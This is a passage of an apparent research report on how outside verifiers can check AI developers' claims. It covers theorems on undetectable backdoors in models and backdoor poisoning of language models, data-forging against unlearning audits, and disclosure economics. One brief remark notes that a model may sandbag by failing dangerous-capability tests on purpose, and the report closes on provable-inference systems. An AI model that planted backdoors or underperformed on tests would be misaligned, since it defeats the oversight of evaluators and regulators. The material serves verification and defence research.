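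The second theorem concerns testers who also have the weights and the training data. For some training methods, no efficient test can distinguish a model with a backdoor from a clean one. The attacker can use the prescribed program and data and tamper only with the random numbers that the program uses. Testers cannot detect the backdoor even if they see those numbers. The theorem holds for a method called random Fourier features if certain problems about grids of points in many dimensions are hard to solve, and for a simple neural network with one hidden layer if it is hard to find a tightly connected group hidden in a random graph.

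Large language models have many layers, so the second theorem does not cover them. The first theorem matters more for outside testing today, because many testers can only send questions and read answers. The theorems also limit what anyone can certify about robustness, because a classifier that resists every small manipulation may look exactly like one that can be fooled on every input.

Zero-knowledge proofs of the finished model's properties cannot remove this limit, since they can only prove that the model passes some efficient check. Checking the training is more promising. The verifier could supply the random numbers, or the two sides could generate them together, and the developer would then prove that it ran the agreed program with them. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This approach also suits only a developer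 hired for its computing power. A developer hired for its expertise designs the training method too, so the verifier has no trusted program to compare it with. Some backdoors also survive further training of the finished model, so the verifier cannot rely on that to remove them.

The theorems affect claim (c) most. The developer can truthfully prove that its model passed and still hold a key that makes the model misbehave. Claim (a) remains provable, but the model that customers receive would then have the same backdoor as the one the testers examined. Claims (b) and (d) concern data and computing, so the theorems do not affect them. But proving (b) would not rule out a backdoor, since the attacker needs no forbidden data.

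### Removing a flaw without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove backdoors without detecting them, and compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see. Its simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n* but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs.

Suppose *n* is 100 and the user wants 17 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which is 65 modulo 100. The user then asks for 77 + 65, which gives 42 modulo 100, the right answer. Each of the three questions has a 15 per cent chance of a wrong answer, so the calculation goes wrong at most 45 per cent of the time. The user repeats it with new random numbers and takes the most common result. An attacker who has corrupted the answer to 17 + 25 gains nothing,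 because the user almost never asks that question.

The method works because addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones. The paper proves similar results for tasks where the true answers are close to a linear formula, a polynomial, or one of a class of simple functions that includes shallow decision trees. These conditions restrict the task but not the model, which can be arbitrarily malicious. Nobody has such a formula for whether a paragraph would help someone build a weapon, so the results do not yet protect the kind of test in claim (c).

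*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data is in a weaker position. The training program has to learn from those examples which inputs should trigger the flaw, so the attacker cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard to learn. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule too.

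Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules of the same form. When the secret key was a single position in the input, the attacker and the defender improved together as they got more examples. When the key was random in a way that made the rule hard to learn, neither did better than chance.

The defender needs the model's weights and a representative sample of inputs that trigger the flaw, which may be hard to get. A dishonest developer could also tamper with the random numbers or write the flaw directly into the weights. Kaneko's theorem is therefore more useful to a developer that distrusts its data suppliers than to a verifier that distrusts the developer.

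### Why the weights cannot show which data were not used

Claim (b) is that certain data played no part in training. A company makes a similar claim when it says it has removed a person's data from a model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that the final weights cannot prove the data was removed, because different datasets can lead to the same weights.

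Training usually processes records in batches and changes each weight by the average of the changes computed from the individual records. Suppose two records give changes of 2 and 6, so the weight changes by 4. If the second record is forbidden, the developer can claim that the batch contained two other records, which give changes of 3 and 5 and therefore the same average. In a real model, the substitutes' average has to match for every weight at once, but only approximately, because a verifier that repeats the step on different hardware has to tolerate small rounding differences.

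Swapping one dataset for another is easier with large batches because the averages of large batches vary less. If *b* is the batch size and σ² measures how much the change to the model varies between records, the chance that a batch's average is more than ε from the overall mean is at most σ²/(*b*ε²). Thudi and colleagues proved that if a developer can choose the batch size and draw unlimited new data from the same source, then for any tolerance above zero, almost every dataset is part of a larger one that the developer could swap for a dataset with no records in common.

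A training log that lists the batches and intermediate weights therefore also cannot prove whether a particular example was used in training. In an experiment with a small model that classifies handwritten digits, the researchers replaced each batch containing a chosen image. They drew many random batches without the image and kept the one whose effect on the weights was closest to the original's. With 1,000 images per batch, the resulting weights differed by about one millionth on the researchers' measure of distance.

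Later researchers dispute how much this matters for logs. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, found that existing forgeries often left mismatches several orders of magnitude larger than those from honestly repeating a training step, so a verifier with a suitably tight tolerance would catch them. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, proved that, under certain mathematical conditions, records able to imitate a given training step are extremely rare. A forger would need unusual data, which a statistical test might flag.

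These replies make a detailed log much better evidence than the original theorem suggests, at least against known forgeries. They don't rule out better forgeries, and they don't make the final weights any stronger as evidence.

A developer can also cheat while keeping an accurate log. It can use the forbidden record to choose substitutes that imitate it, and then actually train on those, so the record still shapes the model. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the verifier has to check the training procedure and may also need restrictions on where the data came from. *zkUnlearner* (2025), a system for proving data removal in zero knowledge, includes defences against two published ways of choosing substitutes.

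Other methods need more access or give weaker evidence. In *Training Witnesses* by Liu and Sharma (2026), the developer produces a signed record during training, but the verifier needs to see the training data to confirm from this record that a sample was left out. The test in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* by Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) needs only the probabilities that a model assigns to each piece of text. It compares them with those of a model that never saw the dataset, since two models that have not seen it tend to rank the pieces more similarly than if one of them had. This gives statistical evidence about a whole dataset, but a single forbidden sequence would make claim (b) false.

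The limit does not apply to (a) or (c), which concern what a given model does rather than how it came about, or to (d), which concerns other training runs. For (b), the developer has to provide evidence about the training process.

### What permitted answers reveal

A verifier can also learn a secret from answers that the developer agreed to give. Suppose a developer has carried out 40 training runs and will disclose totals but no figures for individual runs. The verifier asks two questions:

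| Question | Answer in chip-hours |
|---|---|
| How much computing did all 40 runs use? | 9.3 million |
| How much did the runs outside the northern data centre use? | 8.1 million |

If the verifier knows that only one run took place in the northern data centre, it can subtract one total from the other and learn that this run used 1.2 million chip-hours. A rule against questions about small groups would not have prevented this, since both totals cover at least 39 runs. Zero-knowledge proofs would not have prevented it either, since the verifier needs only the two totals.

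Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced *differential privacy* in 2006. It limits this kind of leak by adding random noise to the answers, so that adding or removing any one record changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where *e* is about 2.72 and ε is a number chosen in advance. A smaller ε gives more privacy. The guarantee is a property of the procedure that produces an answer, so nobody can confirm it by looking at the answer alone. Thudi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about data removal.

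For a total, the usual method adds noise whose average size is the most that one record could contribute, divided by ε. If no run can exceed 2 million chip-hours and ε is 1, each total is off by 2 million on average. The difference between the two totals is off by 3 million on average, which hides the run of 1.2 million. But the verifier's figure for all 40 runs is also off by more than 20 per cent on average. The error is much smaller relative to the total when there are many small records. In a count of documents, one document changes the total by at most 1, so the average error is 1, even if there are millions of documents.

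The protection weakens with each answer. If the developer added fresh noise every time, the verifier could ask the same question 100 times and average the answers, which would cut the typical error to about a tenth. The values of ε for separate answers add up, so the developer has to limit the number of questions or add more noise to each answer.

Differential privacy is a poor fit for claims (b) and (d), because it hides a single forbidden record just as effectively as an innocent one. If a test for (b) wrongly flags a clean dataset 5 per cent of the time and is differentially private with ε = 1, adding one forbidden record can raise the chance of a flag to at most 14 per cent. For (d), the noise conceals a single secret training run in the same way. Differential privacy works better for rules about large proportions of the data, as does repeating part of the training.

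Verifying claim (a) reveals little because it requires only a yes or no about each answer a customer receives. A single pass or fail for (c) also reveals little, but a verifier that can choose new tests after seeing each result can learn much more, since twenty pass-or-fail results are enough to pick out one possibility from a million.

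## What a verifier can infer from what is withheld

A verifier can learn from a refusal as well as from an answer. If a developer publishes one safety result and withholds another, a regulator will wonder why. Economists have studied such disclosure choices for more than forty years, mostly in markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Their theory of voluntary disclosure starts from the result that, under certain conditions, a party that can prove its product's quality cannot gain by hiding that quality.

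### Why silence can mean the worst

Suppose many developers have each measured their model's safety on a scale from 0 to 100, and the scores are spread evenly across that range. Each developer can publish its score with proof or say nothing, but it cannot lie. Each wants the regulator to think its model is as safe as possible.

If the regulator assumes that silent developers are average, it treats silence as a score of 50. Every developer above 50 then does better by publishing. Those still silent average 25, so the regulator lowers its estimate to 25, and everyone between 25 and 50 publishes too. The estimate keeps halving until the regulator treats silence as a score of 0, a process economists call *unravelling*.

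Vague statements unravel in the same way. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six apples", buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a general version with a short argument. A seller can always disclose everything, so no seller gets a worse reputation than full disclosure would give it. Buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so sellers' reputations cannot be better on average than under full disclosure. Each seller therefore gets exactly the reputation full disclosure would give it.

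A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a committed score is at least 60, and the proof would leak nothing else. But if the developer chose the threshold, the regulator can infer that the score is about 60, because a developer with a score of 70 would have proved at least 70. To keep exact scores private, the regulator has to set one threshold for everyone.

If unravelling worked in practice, a verifier that could check whether a declaration was correct would not need to check whether it was complete, because self-interest would lead the prover to disclose the rest. Milgrom notes that this depends on strong assumptions. The buyer must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," disclosure must be free, and a better score must always be worth more to the prover. People must also reason as the theory requires. In *Rules and Commitment in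 Communication*, a laboratory experiment by Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, subjects followed the theory's main predictions, but some communicated more than it predicts.

A yes-or-no decision can stop the unravelling. Suppose the regulator licenses any model whose expected score is at least 70, and every developer above 40 proves only that its score is "at least 40". Their average score is 70, so the regulator licenses them all. A developer scoring 95 has no reason to prove more, because it already gets a licence. Full disclosure is also a stable outcome, in which only developers scoring at least 70 get a licence. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) works out when a sender can do as well by withholding as it could by committing in advance to a reporting rule. The regulator's best defence is to announce beforehand that it will treat "at least 40" as 40.

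The theory also assumes that nobody can fake a good result. That is doubtful for tests of dangerous abilities, where the good result is a low score. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) builds on the observation that a capable AI agent can imitate a less capable one, while the reverse is much harder. A high score on a useful skill is therefore good evidence of the skill, but a model may get a low score on weapons questions by failing on purpose.

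### When evidence may not exist

Company managers often keep quiet about forecasts even when releasing them would not help competitors. One reason, proposed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985), is that outsiders may not know whether a manager has a forecast. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed this explanation further in 1988. An AI developer that stays silent may likewise have a bad result or no result.

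Take 200 developers, of which 100 have tested their models and 100 have not. The regulator cannot tell which are which. Scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the untested models would have scored 50 on average. Let *x* be the score at which a tested developer gains nothing either way. The silent group then consists of:

- the 100 untested developers, whose average is 50
- the *x* tested developers with scores below *x*, whose average is *x*/2.

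The regulator assigns a silent developer the average of the whole group, (5,000 + *x*²/2) / (100 + *x*). A developer at the threshold is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so this average must equal *x*. Multiplying out gives *x*² + 200*x* = 10,000, or (*x* + 100)² = 20,000, so *x* is about 41.4.

The unravelling starts as before but soon stops. The regulator's estimate of a silent developer falls from 50 to 41.7 and then to 41.4, where it stays. Tested developers with scores below about 41 stay silent, and the regulator cannot tell them from untested ones. The estimate of 41 is right on average but can be badly wrong about a particular developer. A developer with a score of 3 gains 38 points by staying silent, and untested developers lose about 9 points each on average because the regulator cannot distinguish them from the low scorers.

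If a share *p* of developers have evidence, and *s* = √(1 − *p*), the threshold is 100*s*/(1 + *s*). A fraction 1 − *s* of the silent developers are then hiding a result.

| Developers with a result | Those below this score stay silent | Share of the silent who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 5% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

A rule that makes everyone run a test therefore changes what a verifier can infer from silence, even if no one has to publish the results. Evidence that a test took place has a similar effect. Dye shows in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has information. For AI, a signed log of the jobs run on the developer's chips could provide that knowledge. An honest developer without results is in a harder position, because proving that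 it never ran the test is as difficult as proving that there was no other training run.

Guttman, Kremer and colleagues (2024) add news, such as leaks and press reports, that may be real or fake and that managers cannot see before deciding whether to disclose. Managers then never disclose below one threshold and always disclose above a higher one. Between the two, they sometimes disclose, which makes their silence harder to interpret.

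### The best three of twenty

A developer can also mislead by publishing only its best results. Suppose it runs 20 safety tests and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The best three will be about 95, 90 and 86. If the developer publishes only these, every published score is true, but their average is about 90, while the average of all 20 is 50.

A verifier that knows there were 20 tests can correct for this. Milgrom analysed a buyer who has time to examine only some of the seller's facts. The seller presents the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one shown. In this example, the other 17 scores lie below 86, the lowest score shown. If they are spread evenly, they average 43, which brings the overall average back to 50. But if the developer had run only three tests, the same three scores would justify an estimate of 90. Milgrom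 suggested studying cases where nobody can verify how many facts the seller has, but did not pursue it.

Repeated runs of a single test create the same problem, because a language model can answer differently each time. If a model passes a test one time in five, its chance of passing three runs out of three is less than 1 per cent. In 20 runs, its chance of passing at least three is 79 per cent. If it does, the developer can publish three genuine passes and withhold the other runs.

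Committing to the list of tests in advance removes the developer's choice:

1. The developer writes down every test, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the exact version of the model, and publishes a commitment to the list.
2. It runs the tests.
3. It reports a result for every item, and the verifier treats a missing result as the worst possible one.

The verifier now knows how many results there should be and can see if any are missing, so unravelling works again. The developer doesn't have to make the results public. If both sides agree on the pass mark beforehand, the developer can prove in zero knowledge that the system passed at least 18 of the 20 committed tests.

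A dishonest developer could still run the tests in private first and list only those it expects to pass. It could also commit to several lists and open only the most flattering one. A public register that accepts one list per model would prevent the second tactic, and having the verifier write some of the tests would make the first much harder. The verifier can also choose which results it sees. If five of the 20 tests failed, three results picked at random will include a failure 60 per cent of the time, and ten will include one 98 per cent of the time.

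A verifier that assumes the worst about everything undisclosed can still be manipulated. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) studies a cautious player who always picks the option with the best guaranteed outcome. In one small example, the opponent truthfully reveals what it would do under one of the two options. This raises that option's guaranteed outcome, so the player switches to it, and the opponent's payoff rises from 2 to 3. A developer could likewise document the effects of the rule it prefers and leave the regulator to assume the worst about the alternative.

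### Secrets worth keeping

A developer may also withhold a safety result for an innocent reason, because the result could reveal a trade secret or show a criminal how to do harm. A law that allows redaction lets the developer do this. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) explains why firms disclose selectively when they hold both commercially sensitive information and information they could safely release.

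In the earlier case where every developer has a score, suppose that publishing does damage worth 10 points. If everyone below some score *x* stays silent, the regulator treats a silent developer as having a score of *x*/2. A developer at the threshold does equally well by publishing, which yields *x* − 10, and by staying silent, which yields *x*/2, so *x* is 20. If the damage is 50 points, nobody publishes, and the regulator learns nothing from silence. The regulator therefore has to judge how much damage publishing would do, while the developer has an incentive to exaggerate it.

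Techniques that prove a claim without revealing the secret behind it reduce what a developer loses by disclosing. They also make silence more suspicious, even from developers that never use them, because a developer that could easily prove its score without exposing its methods can no longer cite trade secrets as the reason for withholding it.

Some parties don't want the verifier to know exactly how good they are. *From Design to Disclosure*, a 2024 paper, considers an agent whose employer would use full knowledge to offer the worst terms the agent could accept. In such cases the agent may not disclose everything, even when evidence is free to provide and everyone knows it exists. A developer might similarly hide how cheaply it could meet a safety rule, for fear that the regulator would tighten the rule.

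### Disclosure on conditions

Rivals may both want the truth to come out but fear revealing it first. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes two countries in a territorial dispute. Country 2's army is either strong or weak, and Country 1 does not know which. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could attack.

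Suppose that the territory is worth 100 and war costs each side 10. A strong Country 2 would win 60 per cent of the time, and a weak one 20 per cent. Country 1 considers the two equally likely. It could offer 50, which even a strong opponent would accept, and keep the other 50. But it does better on average by offering 10, which only a weak opponent would accept. It then keeps 90 half the time and otherwise fights a war worth 30, for an average of 60. If Country 2 is in fact strong, there is a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. Suppose also that an attack on the weak point would gain Country 1 5 and cost Country 2 15. If Country 2 is strong, the possible outcomes are:

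| | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Country 2 refuses inspection, and they fight | 30 | 50 |
| Country 2 admits inspectors without conditions | 55 | 35 |
| Country 2 admits inspectors on conditions | 40 | 60 |

In the last row, Country 2 admits the inspectors only if Country 1 has bound itself to offer 60 and leave the weak point alone. Both sides then do better than in a war. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that binding conditional promises of this kind can make any efficient outcome an equilibrium without a mediator, as long as each side gets at least what it could secure if the others united against it.

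The promises could be computer programs that check each other before disclosing anything. Such checks might never end, since each program would have to simulate the other simulating it. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by having each program, with a small probability, stop checking and cooperate. If that probability is 1 per cent, a cheat can gain at most about 2 per cent of the largest possible payoff.

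Current institutions and AI systems don't have the transparency this requires. Showing a rival the program may also expose the secret it protects. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that requiring the parties to reveal their strategies or source code may be impractical, and that their commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest letting copies of the programs inspect each other inside a sealed box that erases its contents if a copy tries to send out a secret.

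A simpler solution is for Country 2 to reveal its strength without revealing its weak point. The conditions are then unnecessary, according to *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the paper. A zero-knowledge proof can separate facts in this way if they are about committed data.

### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

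On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) cited recent discoveries by AI companies in urging operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI, reporting that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries, and the names of the affected algorithms.

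The unravelling argument is little help to an outsider here, because the companies would have good reason to withhold the details of a moderate weakness as well as a severe one. It is also unclear whether they would prefer the public to overestimate or underestimate the weakness, since a severe one causes alarm but also makes their models look powerful.

Anthropic's earlier behaviour is more informative. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gave details of attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The company is now withholding details of the new weaknesses, which suggests that these do affect such systems. The NSA's notice, which Tsai (2026) quotes in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, confirms that they affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use".

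An outsider can also narrow down where the weaknesses are. The statement excludes the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. One of these relies only on hash functions, so hash-based commitments and Merkle trees are probably safe. The recommended remedy suggests that the weaknesses are in the older methods that the new standards replace, mainly RSA and elliptic curves. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said his company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that both are at risk. A practical attack on either would undermine digital signatures that rely on it, including those that some chips use to report which program they ran.

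The seriousness of the weaknesses is harder to judge. The NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat", while a separate government statement found no "immediate and widespread threat", as EconoTimes reported in *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). The companies wrote that the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public". All three statements could be true if the danger lies in the future or concerns only a few targets. Grossman's buyers would assume the worst that the words allow. But that inference only works if the speaker is free to say more, and the companies may not have been, since they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose.

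Their actions are better evidence because they are expensive. Both companies brought forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. They would be unlikely to do this for a trivial weakness, and they would probably not take months if anyone could already exploit it with few resources. The two separate discoveries also suggest that other laboratories could find the same weaknesses.

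The companies might be able to prove more without publishing the method. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, a full attack that runs in a few hours is easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. An outsider could also check the attack without the code by making a new key pair, sending the company only the public key and asking for the private one. But a correct answer would reveal which algorithm is weak, and Google's experience with its withheld quantum circuit suggests that such a hint can help rivals. If the discovery only makes an attack somewhat faster, the companies may not be able to give such a demonstration. Outsiders then have to rely on people who have seen the evidence, such as the British officials who confirmed that the discovery exists and said it posed "no immediate threat".

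## Measured systems that prove which model gave an answer

A developer can prove claim (a), that customers receive the model outside testers examined, by committing to the model's weights and attaching a SNARK to its answers. Proof systems work with whole numbers, but language models calculate with decimals, so the developer first has to convert the model's arithmetic to whole numbers.

### Turning decimals into whole numbers

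The usual method multiplies every number by a power of two, say 4,096, and rounds the result. A weight of 0.7312 becomes 2,995, and an input of 0.5 becomes 2,048. Their product, 6,133,760, has been scaled by 4,096 twice, so the prover has to divide by 4,096 once. It supplies the quotient 1,497 and the remainder 2,048, and proves that 4,096 × 1,497 + 2,048 equals the product and that the remainder is less than 4,096. Dividing 1,497 by 4,096 gives 0.3655, close to the exact answer of 0.3656.

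Sum-check can prove the matrix products. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, uses a different random test that is short enough to work through. Let *A* again have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), so that their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With a random number, say 10, the test packs each side of the equation into one total:

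- The product gives 19 + 22 × 10 + 43 × 100 + 50 × 1,000 = 54,539.
- The two columns of *A* give 1 + 3 × 100 = 301 and 2 + 4 × 100 = 402.
- The two rows of *B* give 5 + 6 × 10 = 65 and 7 + 8 × 10 = 87.
- Combining these gives 301 × 65 + 402 × 87, which is also 54,539.

If the claimed product is wrong, the two totals will almost certainly differ, as long as the random number comes from a large enough range. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the test takes about two million steps instead of a billion. The prover runs the test inside the proof, so the verifier never sees the weights in *B*.

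The steps between matrix products are harder to prove because they involve roots, divisions and exponentials. One step divides a list of numbers by the square root of their mean square. For the list 3, 4, 5, 6, the squares add up to 86, and the prover supplies a mean of 21, a remainder of 2 and a root of 4. Wang's system adds 1 to the mean to avoid dividing by zero, then checks that the result, 22, lies between 4² and 5². Checking a root this way takes only multiplication and comparison, which is less work than finding one. For exponentials, many systems use an agreed table of inputs and outputs, and the prover shows that its input and output appear as a pair in the table.

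### What a proof used to cost

Early systems proved the answers of image classifiers. In 2021, zkCNN took about a minute and a half for a network with 15 million weights. In 2024, zkLLM took about 15 minutes for a language model with 13 billion weights, according to dcolley's *Verifiable AI Inference* (2026), an informal survey. A 2025 system took about 150 seconds per token (a word fragment) for a Llama model with 8 billion weights, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. At that speed, proving a 500-token answer would take almost 21 hours.

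These figures aren't directly comparable. The 150 seconds are for a single processor core, for example, while later systems use a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large models. But generating proofs was clearly too slow to be practical. As late as February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues wrote in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that the best proofs were thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

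Proving the answers of smaller models was already becoming manageable. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) presented a system that proves all the tokens generated for a prompt. According to the project's readme, *deep prove*, a server without GPUs proves 512 tokens of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in 7.6 minutes. That is about 1.1 tokens per second, compared with 0.05 for an earlier system on similar hardware. In August 2026, a product called Attestable reached 53 tokens per second on one GPU for a model with 31 billion weights, though noze notes that these were alpha results.

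### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic and researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, an open-source prototype. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion weights, which are public, so others can repeat the test. It works in four steps:

1. The provider encodes the weights and publishes a commitment to them. This takes about 39 minutes, and customers download a file of 6.5 MB.
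2. The provider answers a request in the ordinary way.
3. Once the answer is complete, the prover works through the text again in whole-number arithmetic and produces a proof that the committed weights lead to that answer.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment on an ordinary processor, without the weights or a GPU.

One commitment covers about 16 million requests, so it adds only about 0.15 milliseconds of computing per request. The proof consists largely of sum-check, which runs about 2,000 times per request, according to 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*. Its security relies on a hash function rather than elliptic curves, so a quantum computer would probably not break it.

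Llama 4 Maverick is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Many of its layers contain a large set of sub-networks, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The model therefore uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for any one token. The prover has to account only for calculations the model carried out, so its work grows with the 17 billion weights used. The commitment still has to cover all 400 billion, because the next token may use different weights.

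The weights were also too large for the memory of the GPU used in the tests. They take up 232 GB even in a compressed 4-bit format, while the Nvidia H100 holds 80 GB. FlashProve keeps the weights in the host computer's memory and passes them through the GPU in segments, so a single H100 is enough.

The prover's speed depends on how many requests it handles together. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) gives 17 tokens per second for one request and 111 for a batch of 24. A batch of 64 reached 123 but was unreliable on this GPU. These rates count every token in the request, including the customer's prompt. A full batch takes nearly four minutes, so the proof arrives well after the answer.

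In each request, the prompt and answer together can contain at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. That is enough for a short exchange but not for long documents or most work by AI agents. A proof for a request of this length is 18.78 MB, several thousand times the size of the text it covers. Checking it takes about 17 seconds with 24 processor threads and 21 seconds with one, so a customer with an old laptop is at little disadvantage.

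An earlier system, VerInf, had produced proofs for the same model. Proving 1,000 tokens took 14.3 hours and checking took another 17.7 hours, according to 凤凰网's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026), a Chinese news report. VerInf ran on a much weaker machine, so these times are not directly comparable with FlashProve's. But proof size does not depend on the machine, and VerInf's proof was 93.6 GB, about 5,000 times larger than FlashProve's. The two systems did not prove exactly the same task, though that can hardly explain such a large gap.

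### Proving one request in a thousand

FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested, as Pogorelec reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The baseline was the model running on eight H100s with vLLM, a popular serving program. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes this baseline as the time needed to read a text in one pass. Writing an answer token by token usually takes more GPU time per token, so the multiple may be smaller for requests with long answers.

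A provider could not afford to prove every answer at this price, but it could prove a random sample. The table shows the cost and the chance of catching a provider that secretly uses another model for 1,000 out of a million requests.

| Requests proved | Added GPU time at 72 times | Added GPU time at 94 times | Chance of catching the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7,200% | 9,400% | Near certain |
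| 1% | 72% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 7.2% | 9.4% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 10% |

A service that runs on 1,000 GPUs would need about 720 more to prove 1 per cent of its requests, or 72 more to prove 0.1 per cent.

Sampling is most effective against a provider that swaps models to save money, because such a provider must swap often to save much. If it swapped the model for one request in ten, 100 proofs would miss this only about three times in 100,000. Sampling is much weaker against an attacker who alters one important answer. If the provider proved 1 per cent of requests, that attacker would escape detection 99 times in 100. Customers could reduce this risk by asking for a proof whenever an answer matters to them.

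The provider must not know which requests the verifier will select until it has sent the answers. It should also sign each answer, so that it cannot later prove a different one. A missing proof must count as a failed proof, because a provider that swapped the model would otherwise claim a technical fault.

### Which parts a computer has checked

FlashProve defines its protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. The Lean proofs establish that honest proofs pass the protocol, that false claims almost never do (soundness), and that the protocol's proofs reveal nothing about the weights. The release includes a slow verifier written in Lean and a C++ verifier for everyday use. A theorem guarantees that the Lean verifier accepts only statements that the soundness result covers. The C++ verifier agreed with the Lean verifier on every test proof.

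Agreement on test proofs does not rule out a forged proof that only the C++ program would accept. The team also warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match. Lean files make up about 95 per cent of a repository of nearly 400 MB, and 杨 reports that Anthropic's model Claude did most of the work, including writing and reviewing code. A human auditor can skip most of the Lean material because Lean has already checked the proofs, but still has to read the definitions and theorem statements and decide whether they express the intended claims.

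No formal tools cover the program that produces the proofs. This matters more to the provider than to customers, because a mistake in the random numbers that hide the weights could leak information about them, while a faulty prover cannot make a correct verifier accept a false claim. Trail of Bits exploited ordinary programming errors to forge Google's proof about a quantum circuit, so differences between a theorem and its code are a practical concern.

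### When the proved model differs from the served one

Commercial services run models in low-precision floating-point formats, where rounding can depend on the order in which the chip adds numbers. Song points out that FlashProve instead proves an integer copy of the model. The copy and the original usually choose the same next token, but if two candidates have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change the choice. An honest provider may then be unable to prove an answer it produced with the right weights, and would come under suspicion if missing proofs count as failures.

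Missing proofs can also leak information, because whether a proof exists depends on hidden values inside the model. Song shows that a customer who sends enough queries can learn something from the pattern of refusals. A provider could avoid both problems by serving customers the whole-number copy, but would have to give up its usual serving software.

Song's alternative, FlashProve-Next, works with the decimal calculation the service ran. The provider commits to the intermediate values, then proves that randomly chosen blocks are correct to within a rounding tolerance. By default, the system checks 105 samples in each of three categories. If half the computation in a category is wrong, the chance that all 105 samples miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts has less than one chance in a trillion of escaping detection.

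The weakness of this design is that it permits errors in up to half of the computation, so the system may accept every answer from a provider that gets slightly less than half wrong. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the computation requires 2,073 samples in total and makes proving take about 6.6 times as much work. The measured models are also much smaller than FlashProve's. One with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds to prove, and Song has not yet shown that the version used in that test hides everything it should.

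### Cheaper checks

A customer who sees only the text is unlikely to notice an occasional swap to another model. The methods that take less computation therefore need more than the text, usually the model's weights.

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for people who want to use a public model that is too large for their own computers. A server does the matrix products, and the customer checks them and does the remaining steps. Spot checks of each result would probably miss a single wrong entry, so the system uses an error-correcting code that turns one wrong entry into errors in many places, and a few checks are then likely to find one. Encoding the weights takes a lot of computing but is needed only once, and anyone can confirm the result because the weights are public.

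With this method, a laptop received 7 to 15 checked tokens per second from Llama 4, and a desktop with a consumer GPU received 24 to 33. The server did almost no extra work. Merbaum and colleagues contrast these speeds with the 58.8 seconds that FlashProve needs to prove one next token after a prompt of 1,024 tokens. That comparison somewhat overstates their system's advantage, since a single FlashProve proof can cover many generated tokens if the prompt is shorter. A developer who keeps model weights secret could not use their method.

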